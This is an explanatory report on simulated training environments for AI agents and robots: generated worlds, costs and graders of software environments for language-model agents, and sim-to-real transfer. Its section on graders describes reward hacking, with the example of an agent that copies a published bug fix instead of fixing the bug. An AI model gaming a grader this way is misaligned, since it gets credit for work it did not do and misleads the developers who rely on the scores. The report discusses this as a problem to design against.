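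Researchers can compare a generated Minecraft with the real game, but most of Genie's worlds have no original. A developer can check whether a generated kitchen looks realistic, but not whether a pan would really have slid off that stove. The only convincing test is to train an agent in many generated kitchens and see how it does in real ones, which brings back some of the expense that simulation was supposed to avoid.

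### Adding explicit geometry

Storing part of the world outside the neural network can reduce forgetting. A program could record that a cup is in the cupboard and leave the network to draw it. Google DeepMind considers hybrids of code, language models and generated images promising, according to The Indian Express. In one Genie 4 experiment, a Gemini model writes out the steps of a robot's task while Genie generates the pictures, but the written steps don't record where everything is.

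Wang, Chou and colleagues describe 3D World Simulator in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026). Five cameras record a robot's workspace as a cloud of coloured 3D points. One network compresses the points into a coarse grid of small cubes, called voxels, and another predicts how the grid will change when the robot's two arms move. The first network then turns the predicted grid back into points, which a program can draw from any angle. Because every view is drawn from the same points, objects' positions are consistent across views. The points can also include the predicted pressure on the robot's fingertips.

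The system predicts 50 frames per second on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Training each network took about 16 hours on one such card, so the computation would cost less than $100 even at the rental price of an H100. The training data came from people operating the robot for about two hours on each of six tasks, including folding cloth and threading rope.

The new system's predicted shapes were more accurate than those of three video models and three older three-dimensional models, averaged over the six tasks and all 200 steps of each prediction. Its error on a measure of the distance between predicted and real points was 7.7, compared with 10.4 for the best video model and 13.8 for the best of the older three-dimensional models. All three of those older models did worse than the video models, so explicit geometry is not enough by itself. Older three-dimensional models typically have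 to follow individual points from frame to frame, which is hard when a hand or a fold of cloth hides them, whereas the new system avoids this problem by predicting the whole grid.

Wang and colleagues also report that robots trained only on data from the simulator performed about as well as robots trained on real data. Their project page shows real robots trained this way folding cloth, inserting a plug and pushing a T-shaped block. If this result holds up, the simulator gets contact between objects right as well as their appearance, because a robot that had learned the wrong contacts would probably fail to insert a plug.

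But "only" describes the training of the program that controls the robot. The simulator had already learned from two hours of real practice at the same task, with the same kind of robot in the same small workspace. The robots also learned by imitating demonstrations, so they didn't search for weaknesses in the simulator as a reinforcement learner would. The simulator saves real data only if a robot trained directly on real data would need more than two hours of it to perform as well. A stronger test would give both methods the same two hours of recordings and then try the robots on objects or positions absent from the recordings.

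There are already signs of where the simulator would fail such a test. Wang and colleagues warn users of their online demonstration that the cloth "will look strange" if they move the arms somewhere the training data doesn't cover. They trained another version on 215 hours of recordings of 198 everyday objects and used it to plan movements for objects that weren't in its training data. But that version predicts only the objects, and everything outside a manually chosen workspace has to be static or simple enough to model with ordinary formulas. It simulates a tabletop well, though a robot that has to carry the folded towel to another room would need a much larger simulated world.

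## Software environments for language-model agents

An agent that works on a computer doesn't need a simulated physical world, only files, programs and web pages. A developer can often copy these exactly, just as a program can reproduce the game of Go. Language models now do much of their practice in such environments. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a data supplier, involved reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. These environments are expensive to build, though running them takes very little computation.

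### What an environment contains

Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at AI developers and environment start-ups for Epoch AI, which published the results by early 2026. In the environments they describe, the agent clicks or runs code, changing files or a copy of an application. Each task has an instruction and a grader that scores the result. The grader can be a program or another language model with a list of criteria.

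One example is a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings, prices and filters. The agent reads a structured description of each page and clicks or types in response. A task might ask for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the grader checks the answer. An application like this can support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment often has only one task, because setting up another set of program files is fairly cheap.

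### One coding task in a training run

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how a project called SWE-rebench automatically creates tasks from bug reports and fixes on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. For example, one person might have reported that a program mishandled 29 February, and another might have posted a fix with tests. SWE-rebench restores the code from before the fix, and a language model works out how to install it. The tests then run in a container, an isolated set of files and programs that behaves like a separate computer. A task is valid only if at least one test fails before the fix, every failing test passes after it, and nothing else breaks. SWE-rebench started with 450,000 proposed code changes and kept 21,336 tasks, less than 5%.

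During training, the developer might start 64 copies of the container. In each copy, the agent gets the bug report and the old code, then reads files, edits them and runs commands. A step is one command and its output. When the agent finishes, the grader runs the tests that came with the original fix.

Suppose six of the 64 attempts pass. The average score is then about 0.09, so a passing attempt scores 0.91 above average and a failing one 0.09 below. The training algorithm makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts slightly less likely. If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, every attempt scores the same as the average and the agent learns nothing. Several of the people Barber and Denain questioned therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% to 3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts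 is 73%. Once the model solves a task about 70% of the time, the developer may replace it with a harder one.

### Why the build cost dominates

Suppose each attempt uses two processor cores for an hour. At Nebius's list price of $0.015 per core-hour, that costs 3 cents, plus something for memory. In the same hour, the model might write 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would cost $7.50 at $15 per million. The environment is then about 0.4% of the bill, and even a container ten times as expensive would raise its share to only about 4%. According to Kourabi and Patel, some developers can run more than 10,000 instances at once. Running 10,000 two-core instances would cost about $300 an hour.

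Building a task costs much more per attempt than running its container. If a developer pays $1,000 for a task and uses it for 320 attempts, the build cost (B/N in the cost formula) adds about $3 to each attempt, 100 times the cost of running the container (e).

Most people who discussed prices with Barber and Denain said a task costs $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and according to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds, which would come to at least a few million dollars. One person mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack. If that copy supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Two founders said that exclusive rights make a deal four to five times as expensive. These figures come from a small number of anonymous people, some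 of whom sell environments, so they indicate roughly how much things cost rather than a market average.

Most of the money probably pays for expert labour. Contractors design tasks, write model solutions and specify what should earn a reward. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays figures that The Information obtained for Mercor, a company that hires such experts for AI developers. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, and roughly two thirds went to contractors. These figures cover all of Mercor's data and evaluation work, not only environments. Mercor moved further into environments in July by buying the start-up Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). By November, investors valued Mercor at $20 billion,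 according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

Estimates of spending on environments alone differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expects it to grow three to five times in 2026. If it started at $50 million, it would reach at most $250 million. Wing VC, an investment firm, later put money into an environment builder (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). The firm has more reason to exaggerate this market than to play it down, so its lower figure deserves some weight.

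Even $1 billion would be only about 5% of OpenAI's projected spending on research computation in 2026, which Barber and Denain put at $19 billion. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* argues that human data for the later stages of training costs more than the computation for those stages. Both claims may be right, because research computation also includes early training and many experiments.

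### How much computation does a task use?

A badly made task also wastes the computation the agent spends on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate this at

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480

for one training run. They assume that a developer uses each task five times across research and production, for a total of $2,400. On this basis, they predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. They wrote this for Mechanize, a company that sells environments to AI developers and would benefit if its customers agreed.

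The $2,400 was a forecast for about a year ahead, although Barber and Denain cite it as if it described current training. When Erdil and colleagues made the forecast in August 2025, they thought advanced tasks took around 100,000 tokens, which gives $96 per run and $480 over five uses. They assumed that attempts would become five times as long within a year. They also used the $15 that xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output, and xAI's own costs were presumably lower. They justify this by arguing that xAI could have sold the same computation to customers, but that is true only if enough customers wanted to buy it. If the true cost is a third of the price, the $2,400 falls to $800.

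A much lower estimate appears on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It assumes 100 to 1,000 attempts at a hard software task, at $0.10 to $1 each, for a total of $10 to $1,000. Erdil and colleagues' figure of 320 attempts is within the blog's range, so the two estimates differ mostly in the cost per attempt.

A training run usually spreads its attempts over many tasks. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents for up to 96 updates with 1,024 attempts each, but used 3,315 tasks, so each task got about 30 attempts on average. One reader objected that the estimate above could be 10 to 100 times too low, because a run might have 100 updates with 100 attempts each. The reader seems to have counted the attempts for a whole run as if they were all for one task.

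A task may therefore cost about as much as the computation spent on it. Whether developers should spend equally on both still depends on how much more an agent learns from a $2,000 task than from a $200 one, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of this.

### Graders that reward the wrong thing

The people Barber and Denain questioned consistently said that resistance to reward hacking mattered most to an environment's quality. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designer intended. In the date example, the agent might search the internet for the published fix, or find it in later versions of the code that the designer forgot to delete. Training would then make the agent better at finding answers instead of fixing bugs. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust.

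A grader can also be accurate about what it tests but test too little. Many fixes may pass the same tests, including some that make the program harder to maintain. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* argues that as long as parts of an engineer's work can't be graded, nobody can know whether an AI could do the whole job independently.

Wang and colleagues compared three graders: a language model that read the record of each attempt, a program that compared the environment's database before and after, and a language model given both the record and the program's findings. With these graders, agents with eight billion parameters scored 55.5, 60.0 and 65.9 respectively on a test of choosing and using software tools. When the environment malfunctioned, the program could fail an agent that had done everything right. The combined grader was sometimes inconsistent, with GPT-5.1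 giving different verdicts on about 9% of attempts when it judged each one five times.

Their rewards penalised an agent whenever it failed to use a tool in the required format, even when refusing was sensible. After training, the eight-billion-parameter agent's score on tests of recognising when no tool fits fell from 76.4 to 70.8, and the researchers think this penalty was the likely cause.

### Buggy copies, long jobs and simulated people

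Developers buy copies of websites because an agent in training can't place thousands of real orders and then undo them, and because website owners may refuse access. Amazon blocks most AI agents and has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping tool. But the copies can be faulty. One researcher told Barber and Denain that there are many "useless bad environments" because people generate buggy websites with AI. For example, if the back button in a copy empties the basket, an agent may learn never to go back.

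Long jobs are a problem because each attempt produces only one score. If a job takes 50 million tokens and the agent generates 100 per second, an attempt lasts nearly six days. At $15 per million tokens, it costs $750, and 64 attempts cost $48,000. A simulated clock can skip the weekend between an email and its reply, but not the time the agent spends generating tokens. Scoring parts of the job separately would give the agent more to learn from, but would also add graders that it might exploit.

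Real jobs also involve other people. Kourabi and Patel describe environments that combine Slack, a web browser and a code editor, so that a colleague can ask for a change halfway through the work. A fixed script can send that request, but it can't answer an unexpected question. A language model can do both, and it adds little to the cost if it writes only a few messages. But even if the software is copied perfectly, an agent trained with simulated people may be badly prepared for real ones. A simulated customer is probably more patient and articulate than many real customers, and rarely has a reason to hide what she wants. The agent could also learn which phrases satisfy the particular model that plays the customer.

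### A language model that plays the environment

Instead of building an application, researchers can have a language model predict how it would respond. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with DreamGym, described in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on records of agents using real environments, together with written explanations of why each action had its effect. During practice, this model receives the agent's action, the history and similar past examples. It reasons about the consequences, then writes a description of the next page and determines whether the agent has succeeded. It also generates variations of tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

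DreamGym was tested on an online shop, text-based household chores, and WebArena, a set of realistic websites that is slow and difficult to reset. The table shows the average success rate across three agents and two training algorithms.

| Training | Online shop | Household chores | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real steps | 64% | 70% | 6% |
| DreamGym only | 63% | 64% | 12% |
| DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps | 70% | 71% | 12% |

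Chen and colleagues describe practice in DreamGym as about equal to real practice in the first two environments, but it was worse in all six comparisons on household chores. On WebArena, DreamGym did better than real practice and took between a fifth and a third of the time. In their text, they claim success rates above 30% there, but the results they list range from 9% to 15%. As with 3D World Simulator, "DreamGym only" doesn't count the real data used to train the simulator. Skills learned in the shop carried over to WebArena, but skills learned on websites carried over poorly to household chores.

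This method loses the main compute saving of software environments. If the agent and the model that simulates its world are the same size and process equally many tokens, the environment uses about 25% of the total compute, since training the agent also takes compute. That share rises if the simulating model reasons at every step.

### Models that write environments as code

A language model can also write the application once, as a program that then runs on an ordinary processor. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 write 1,000 such environments, starting from little more than the names of 100 popular websites. For each one, GPT-5 invented ten tasks, designed a database to support them, filled it with sample records, and wrote the tools and the checks for the grader. Whenever the code crashed, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again, up to five times. The environments averaged 35 tools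 and about 2,000 lines of code.

This cost less than a dollar per environment, or under 10 cents per task, thousands of times less than the prices people quoted to Barber and Denain. Two language models inspected 100 of the environments and found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, respectively. They classified 14% and 11.5% of the tasks as impossible because of these bugs. Many of the other bugs affected only unusual inputs, and environment errors spoiled only about 4% of attempts during training.

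Wang and colleagues also trained agents on the same tasks with GPT-5 simulating the environment. The table shows the eight-billion-parameter agent's scores on tests that neither method used for training.

| Test | Before training | GPT-5 plays the environment | GPT-5 writes it as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and using tools | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
| Customer service | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| Real online services | 6.7 | 6.2 | 11.2 |

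Code also produced better overall results on all three tests for the smaller and larger agents, though sometimes only slightly. One likely reason is that code keeps a record of an earlier order, which generated worlds tend to lose. The result doesn't prove that code would outperform DreamGym, whose model was trained on real records.

Variety was important. The smallest agent performed much worse after training in only ten environments, substantially better after training in 100, and better still after training in 526. But the gains were mostly on easy problems. On the tool-use test, the eight-billion-parameter agent improved by 26.7 points on simple problems but by only 1.1 on hard ones. Cheap environments therefore seem good for teaching an agent to use tools correctly, but there is much less evidence that they teach it to carry out long, difficult plans.

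Other projects check their environments more thoroughly. *CrossEnv* (2026) describes a program that tests whether each tool returns the right information, changes only the right data and handles invalid requests. The program sends failures back for repair. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) keeps an environment only if a known solution passes its grader. This check would catch many impossible tasks, but it would miss a grader that also accepts wrong solutions.

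### Can a model build a world that teaches it something new?

A model can set problems that it can't reliably solve. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, in which a language model inserts a subtle error into working code and keeps the error if at least one test then fails. Finding the error without knowing where it is may be much harder than inserting it. The model can also direct practice at its own weaknesses. *EnvSched* (2026) mentions a system called Agent-World that identifies what an agent does badly and writes tasks to practise it.

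GPT-5 wrote tasks for Wang and colleagues that were difficult even for models of similar strength. GPT-5.1 solved 36% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 63%, and both failed just under a third. If bugs made at most 14% of the tasks impossible, they explain less than half of these shared failures. But the agents trained on these tasks were far smaller than GPT-5, so they may only have learned to do what GPT-5 could already do. A better test would be to train a model in worlds it had written itself, then measure its performance on real work.

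A generated environment can pass all its checks and still be wrong about the outside world. If a model generates a customs office on the mistaken premise that a form needs two signatures, the office, its tests and its grader will all require two. Every check will pass, and practice in the environment will reinforce the mistake. The check in *ASTRA* (2026), which accepts a generated tool if its output contains an answer already on file, has the same limitation unless that answer came from a reliable source. *EnvFactory* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by having its system explore real online resources before it builds anything.

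A model can also include real components whose behaviour it doesn't have to predict. If the task is to make a program run faster, the grader can time it on a real computer. Nobody needs to know the best solution in advance, so an agent could discover a method that nobody had thought of. No such component exists for an angry customer, so the model has to rely on descriptions of angry customers in its training data, or the developer has to find real ones.

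## Why skills learned in simulation fail in reality

Agents trained in simulation usually perform worse in reality, a loss called the sim-to-real gap. *DEXTERA* (2026) tested three robot control programs that had practised a set of handling tasks only in simulation. On average, they succeeded in 62% of simulated trials but only 29% of real ones. More simulated practice may not reduce the gap, because the agent may only get better at handling simulated objects.

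### Where simulators go wrong

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) traces the loss of performance to many differences between simulated and real robots. The simplest is a wrong number in the simulator, which may have the right equation for friction but the wrong value for a particular mug. The true value also changes when the mug gets wet. A robot that practised with too much friction will grip the real mug too lightly.

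Other errors come from physics that the simulator leaves out. Most simulators treat a robot's parts as perfectly stiff, but real arms bend under load and real gears have some slack. Few simulators model the battery. As its voltage drops, the motors get weaker, so a jump that worked on a full battery may fall short an hour later.

Simulated motors also tend to respond to commands instantly. On a real robot, a command passes through a communication link, the manufacturer's control software and the power electronics, and the software may smooth or limit the command in ways the manufacturer doesn't disclose. If the total delay is 40 milliseconds, a robot that acts 50 times per second is always two steps late, and a cup sliding at one metre per second moves four centimetres before the motors respond.

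Simulated images are often too clean. Simple renderers model a perfect lens, while real cameras produce flare and distort objects that move quickly. Real depth sensors also leave gaps at the edges of objects. An agent trained in simulation may learn to rely on a visual clue, such as a perfectly sharp outline, that is missing from real images.

An agent can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as agents do in learned world models. If simulated fingers can sink slightly into a light bulb, the agent may learn a grip that works only because of the overlap. *ExoStart* (2025), which trained robot hands in simulation from human demonstrations, warns of this. Its hands did worse at installing a bulb because the simulator didn't reproduce the insertion accurately.

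### How small errors add up

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. A policy's value is the expected total reward from following it, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by gᵗ and g is the discount factor. If every reward lies between 0 and R, no policy can have a value above R + gR + g²R + …, which equals R/(1 − g).

Now suppose that the simulator's predictions are slightly wrong. Let d be the largest total-variation distance between the simulated and the real probabilities of the next state, meaning the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If d is 0.001 and the simulator gives a mug a 1% chance of slipping in the next step, the true chance is between 0.9% and 1.1%. According to the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, the policy's value in the simulator then differs from its real value by at most

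g × d × R / (1 − g)².

This assumes that the simulator gets the rewards right. At each step, the simulation diverges from reality with probability at most d. A divergence can lose at most all the reward the policy might have earned from the next step onwards, gR/(1 − g), so the expected loss per step is at most gdR/(1 − g). Summing over all steps with the same discounting divides this by 1 − g again, so the total expected loss is at most gdR/(1 − g)².

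With g = 0.99 and R = 1, the highest possible value is 100. If d = 0.001, the error can be as large as 9.9, or about a tenth of the maximum.

The error can be largest in long tasks. As a share of the maximum value, the bound is gd/(1 − g), or roughly d times the number of steps that matter to the agent. That number is about 100 when g = 0.99 and about 1,000 when g = 0.999. For a robot that acts 50 times per second, 1,000 steps take 20 seconds, and over that span the same d of 0.001 allows an error of up to 99.9% of the maximum. Keeping the bound to about a tenth of the maximum would require every step to be ten times as accurate.

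*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the lemma overstates the error on long tasks, because it keeps counting new divergences between simulation and reality after the two have already diverged. The paper's bound gives 9% for the shorter task and 50% for the longer one. The paper also proves that no tighter bound is possible, using a case like a robot holding a cup. In one world the robot never drops the cup and earns a reward at every step. In the other it drops the cup with probability d at each step and earns nothing after that. An agent trained in the inaccurate simulator can lose up to twice the bound, because the simulator may overestimate the value of the policy the agent learned and underestimate the value of the best one.

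Real errors are often smaller than the lemma's worst case. Most mistakes are easier to recover from than dropping a cup. A robot that sees the cup in the wrong place, for example, can reach for it again. Some errors also cancel out. The lemma assumes the largest error everywhere, although many errors occur in situations the agent never meets. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the error over the situations a policy reaches in the simulator, so a bad model of fire does no harm if the policy never lights the stove. This is less reassuring for reinforcement learning, which tends to find situations that look better in the simulator than they are in reality.

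The lemma is a poor way to predict whether a particular robot will succeed. Suppose the simulator and reality are both deterministic, and the cup's position differs between them by the width of a hair. No outcome in one then exactly matches an outcome in the other, so d is 1 and the bound is useless, even though the robot would never detect the difference.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests that, because the bound can't be improved, progress has to come from training simulators with the policy in mind. Aljalbout and colleagues cite some evidence for this approach, in which a model that was accurate mainly where the robot earned high rewards led to better control than a uniformly accurate one. A developer can therefore save computation by simulating some situations less accurately if a competent agent would avoid them, provided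 the agent still learns to do so.

### Measuring the real system

The obvious remedy is to correct the simulator's numbers. Engineers send the same commands to the real and simulated robots, compare the movements, and adjust the numbers until the movements match. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues did this at OpenAI with a robot hand that moved freely in the air (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). They found that the simulator also had the fingers' mechanism wrong. The last two joints of each simulated finger bent by about the same amount, whereas on the real hand the joint nearer the palm bent first. They added simulated tendons and pulleys, refitted the numbers, and got much better performance.

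This takes very little computation. Trying 100,000 settings against a one-minute recording requires 69 days of simulated movement, which would cost about $2 at the $10.50 per simulated year calculated earlier for a robot hand. The engineers' time and the use of the robot cost far more, and both are part of the build cost.

Measurements can't supply physics that the simulator lacks. Some researchers therefore train a neural network on the differences between simulated and real movements and add its corrections to the simulator's output, but this means running the network on every step. Measurements also go out of date when the equipment changes. Akkaya and colleagues had a network that turned a block to an average of 18.8 target positions in a row. When they ran it again on their modified equipment, the average fell to 4.0.

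### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation is a way to train an agent in an inaccurate simulator by varying the simulation so widely that the real world looks to the agent like another variant. Before each rollout, the program draws new random values for properties such as friction, weight, delays and lighting. A grip that works for only one value of friction will often fail, so the agent has to learn one that works for many.

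Akkaya and colleagues trained a network to judge a Rubik's cube's orientation from simulated pictures. When the pictures were unvaried, its error was 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on real photographs. Training on varied pictures instead changed these errors to 7 and 8 degrees.

Choosing the ranges by hand is difficult, so they automated the process. Training begins with a single simulator, set to the measured values. From time to time, the program moves one property to the edge of its current range and tests the agent there. The range grows if the agent does well and shrinks if it does badly. The table shows how many consecutive target positions the hand reached with a plain block, out of a maximum of 50.

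| Training method | Training time | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges fixed by hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, early in the run | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic ranges, later in the same run | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic ranges, end of the same run | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, a longer and larger run | – | 46.7 | 32.0 |

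Each result on the real hand is an average of only ten trials, but the difference between the two 13.8-day runs is too large to be due to chance. The two runs scored nearly the same in simulation, so a developer who tested only in simulation would have picked the wrong one.

Randomisation adds almost nothing to the computation per step, because a slippery block takes as long to simulate as a rough one, but the agent needs more steps to learn. In the automatic run, most of the improvement on the real hand came after the first four days. At Nebius's prices, the run would cost about $1,300 up to the first test and $28,000 in full. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new agents with fixed ranges, the agents took longer to learn with wider ranges. They suspect that an agent might never learn a hard task if the ranges were wide from the start.

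Faster simulators have made training in simulation affordable. *DexSim2Real* (2026) gave each simulation-trained method in its comparison 48 GPU-hours, or about $144 at $3 per GPU-hour, for six tasks such as pouring and inserting a peg.

### Adapting during use

An agent that must use the same grip for every possible level of friction will squeeze harder than it usually needs to. It does better if it can estimate the friction and adjust. Akkaya and colleagues gave their network a memory and found signs that it learned about the particular hand and cube as it used them, without any change to its parameters.

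Rapid motor adaptation, a method developed for walking robots, trains this ability directly. The true friction and load are known in simulation, so one network first learns to walk using them. A second network then learns to estimate them from the robot's recent movements. On the real robot, where the true values are unavailable, the first network uses these estimates instead.

Adaptation adds computation to the agent rather than to the environment. In Makoviychuk and colleagues' experiments with the cube-turning hand, a network with memory took about six times as long to train as one without. On the real robot, the extra computation is negligible. But an agent can adapt only to differences similar to those it encountered in training. Training on stiff objects of varying weight, for example, won't prepare it to handle a sponge.

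### Rebuilding real scenes

A developer can make a simulated copy of the kitchen where the robot will work, instead of preparing the robot for every kitchen. A program reconstructs the shapes from photographs, and the developer or another program assigns weights, friction and hinges. The robot then practises on many variations of the copy. *DEXTERA* starts from a single image, and *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) starts from one video of a person doing the task.

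Cameras miss some of what a simulated copy needs, such as whether a carton is full or which way a cupboard door opens. Aljalbout and colleagues find that the methods for inferring hinges and moving parts from video still leave a considerable gap. Even so, the copies can be quite good. In *DEXTERA*, 343 of 390 movements (88%) succeeded when the physical robots replayed them. The trained programs succeeded much less often, so most of the drop in performance probably came from what the robots saw and how they reacted to it, and less from the simulated physics.

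Each new scene must be rebuilt in simulation, which adds to the cost, and the agent may need a new training run for each one. The copies may be more useful for testing. *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) describes a method from World Labs, a company that makes generated three-dimensional worlds and acquired the robotics firm SceniX in July 2026. World Labs tested successive versions of its control programs in 2,000 simulated and 100 real trials each, and reports that they ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality. If each trial lasts half a minute, 2,000 simulated trials would cost less than $8, even at the $4,000 per simulated year estimated earlier for folding towels. World Labs published this comparison for only one task, in which two robot arms pass a cube between them, and it provided a chart but no measure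 of how closely the rankings agreed.

### Results on real robots

OpenAI's robot hand had solved a Rubik's cube in simulation by July 2017, but took more than two years to solve one in reality. The final system used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, generated by 64 GPUs and nearly 30,000 processor cores running for several months. Renting that hardware at Nebius's prices would cost about half a million dollars a month. An ordinary program worked out the moves, and the hand only had to carry them out. In most experiments, sensors built into the cube measured how far its faces had turned. OpenAI reported a success rate of 60%, or 20% for the hardest scrambles.

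*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, describes a more recent system, MolmoBot, which learned from 1.7 million simulated demonstrations. Scripted programs produced the demonstrations with varied lighting, friction and camera positions. The table compares MolmoBot's results with those of the other studies.

| Task | Source | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube, one hand | OpenAI | 60% (hardest scrambles 20%) |
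| Picking up and placing objects on a table | *MolmoB0T* | 79% |
| Pulling open a door | *MolmoB0T* | 2 of 9 attempts |
| Six combinations of handling task and robot | *DEXTERA* | 16% to 37% |
| Seven tasks with a robot hand | *Video2Sim2Real* | 96% |
| Various tasks with a robot hand | *ExoStart* | Over 50% |

The tasks differ too much for these rates to show which method is best. *Video2Sim2Real* tested its policies from ten starting positions per task, a much narrower test than MolmoBot's unfamiliar rooms and objects. But it also compared training methods on the same seven tasks, and the choice of method mattered a lot. Reinforcement learning that controlled only the fingers succeeded in 16 of 35 real trials, and letting it control the arm as well made it no more robust. Pure imitation succeeded in 2 of 35, and the hand often touched the object without holding it firmly.

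MolmoBot's 79% success rate over 120 trials is the strongest evidence that simulation can be enough for simple handling. A leading model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data scored 39% in the same tests. Neither MolmoBot nor the programs in *DEXTERA* show what simulation could achieve without earlier training. MolmoBot started from a model already trained on large numbers of images and captions, and one of the three *DEXTERA* programs had already trained on real robots. Hardware faults also disrupted MolmoBot's attempts to open doors, so its poor result there is weak evidence about the simulator.

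Ai2 attributes the success to training on varied environments and objects, which it says matters more than repeating one scenario. The experiments in *MolmoB0T* only partly support this. More demonstrations improved picking, but when the researchers held the number of demonstrations at 50,000, adding environments made little difference. Adding kinds of object helped in simulation, but the benefit on the real robot soon levelled off. With only 30 real trials for each version, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. If the result for environments is right, a developer can spend less on designing rooms and more on generating demonstrations.

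Soft objects remain the least certain case. *MolmoB0T* leaves them out because its simulator can't reproduce them accurately. World Labs claims to have trained robots entirely in simulation to route and plug in cables, and says they worked for an hour without human help. If each attempt took 30 seconds, that would be 120 successes in a row, which would suggest a failure rate below about 2.5%. But World Labs doesn't say how many attempts there were, whether the robots sometimes needed a second try, or whether it chose the best of several hours. It also claims to have used "zero real-world training data", but doesn't count the real demonstrations and measurements it used to rebuild each task. World Labs is reporting on its own product, and no one else has repeated the tests yet.

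### Why walking transfers more easily

Simulation has been much more successful for teaching robots to walk than to handle objects. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that industry widely uses four-legged and humanoid robots trained in simulation, whereas turning an object within the hand remains difficult. Commercial use is better evidence than a few dozen laboratory trials, though it doesn't show how often the robots fall.

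Simplified contact physics is one reason that hand skills transfer from simulation less well than walking does. To simulate walking, engineers mostly need an accurate model of the robot's body, which they can measure once. The ground varies, but it is usually firm and doesn't move when the robot steps on it. A robot hand constantly handles new objects, touches them in many places at once, and moves them with every touch.

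A walking robot can also manage with sensors that are fairly easy to simulate, such as those that measure its joint angles and tilt. Handling objects usually requires cameras, and the hand tends to block the view at the moment of contact. This is one reason imitation failed in *Video2Sim2Real*, even though its policy took three-dimensional points as input, which usually differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do. Touch sensors could supply the missing information, but they are hard to simulate too. *Closing the Reality Gap* addresses this difficulty by combining simulated touch with careful measurement of the motors.

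Small errors also matter less in walking than in handling objects. If a foot slips, the next step can correct it, and many slightly different steps will keep the robot upright. But a robot has to align a plug with its socket to within a millimetre or so, and a glass it drops stays broken, much like the cup in Lobel and Parr's worst case. Handling errors matter less if the robot can try again. MolmoBot's training data include failed grasps followed by new attempts, and the training gives the new attempts three times the usual weight.

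## How much simulated data is worth compared with real data

In robot training, one simulated step usually replaces less than one real step. Each additional simulated step tends to replace even less, so a developer who already has a lot of simulated data may gain almost nothing by generating more.

### Measuring an exchange rate

To measure how much real data a unit of simulated data replaces, researchers first train agents on different amounts of real data alone and plot their performance. They then train another agent on R units of real data and S units of simulated data, and use the plot to find R*, the amount of real data alone that would have given the same performance. On average, each simulated unit replaced (R* − R)/S real units. If the simulator learned from real recordings, as 3D World Simulator did, R should include them.

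Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, did this for a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The robot learned by imitating up to 150 demonstrations from a person steering the real robot and up to 2,000 that a planning program generated in simulation.

| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data alone | Best result with simulated data added |
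|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | No improvement |

With 50 real demonstrations and 2,000 simulated ones, the robot did almost as well as with 150 real ones. The simulated demonstrations therefore replaced about 100 real ones, so each was worth about 0.05 of a real demonstration. This estimate is rough because each result comes from only 20 trials.

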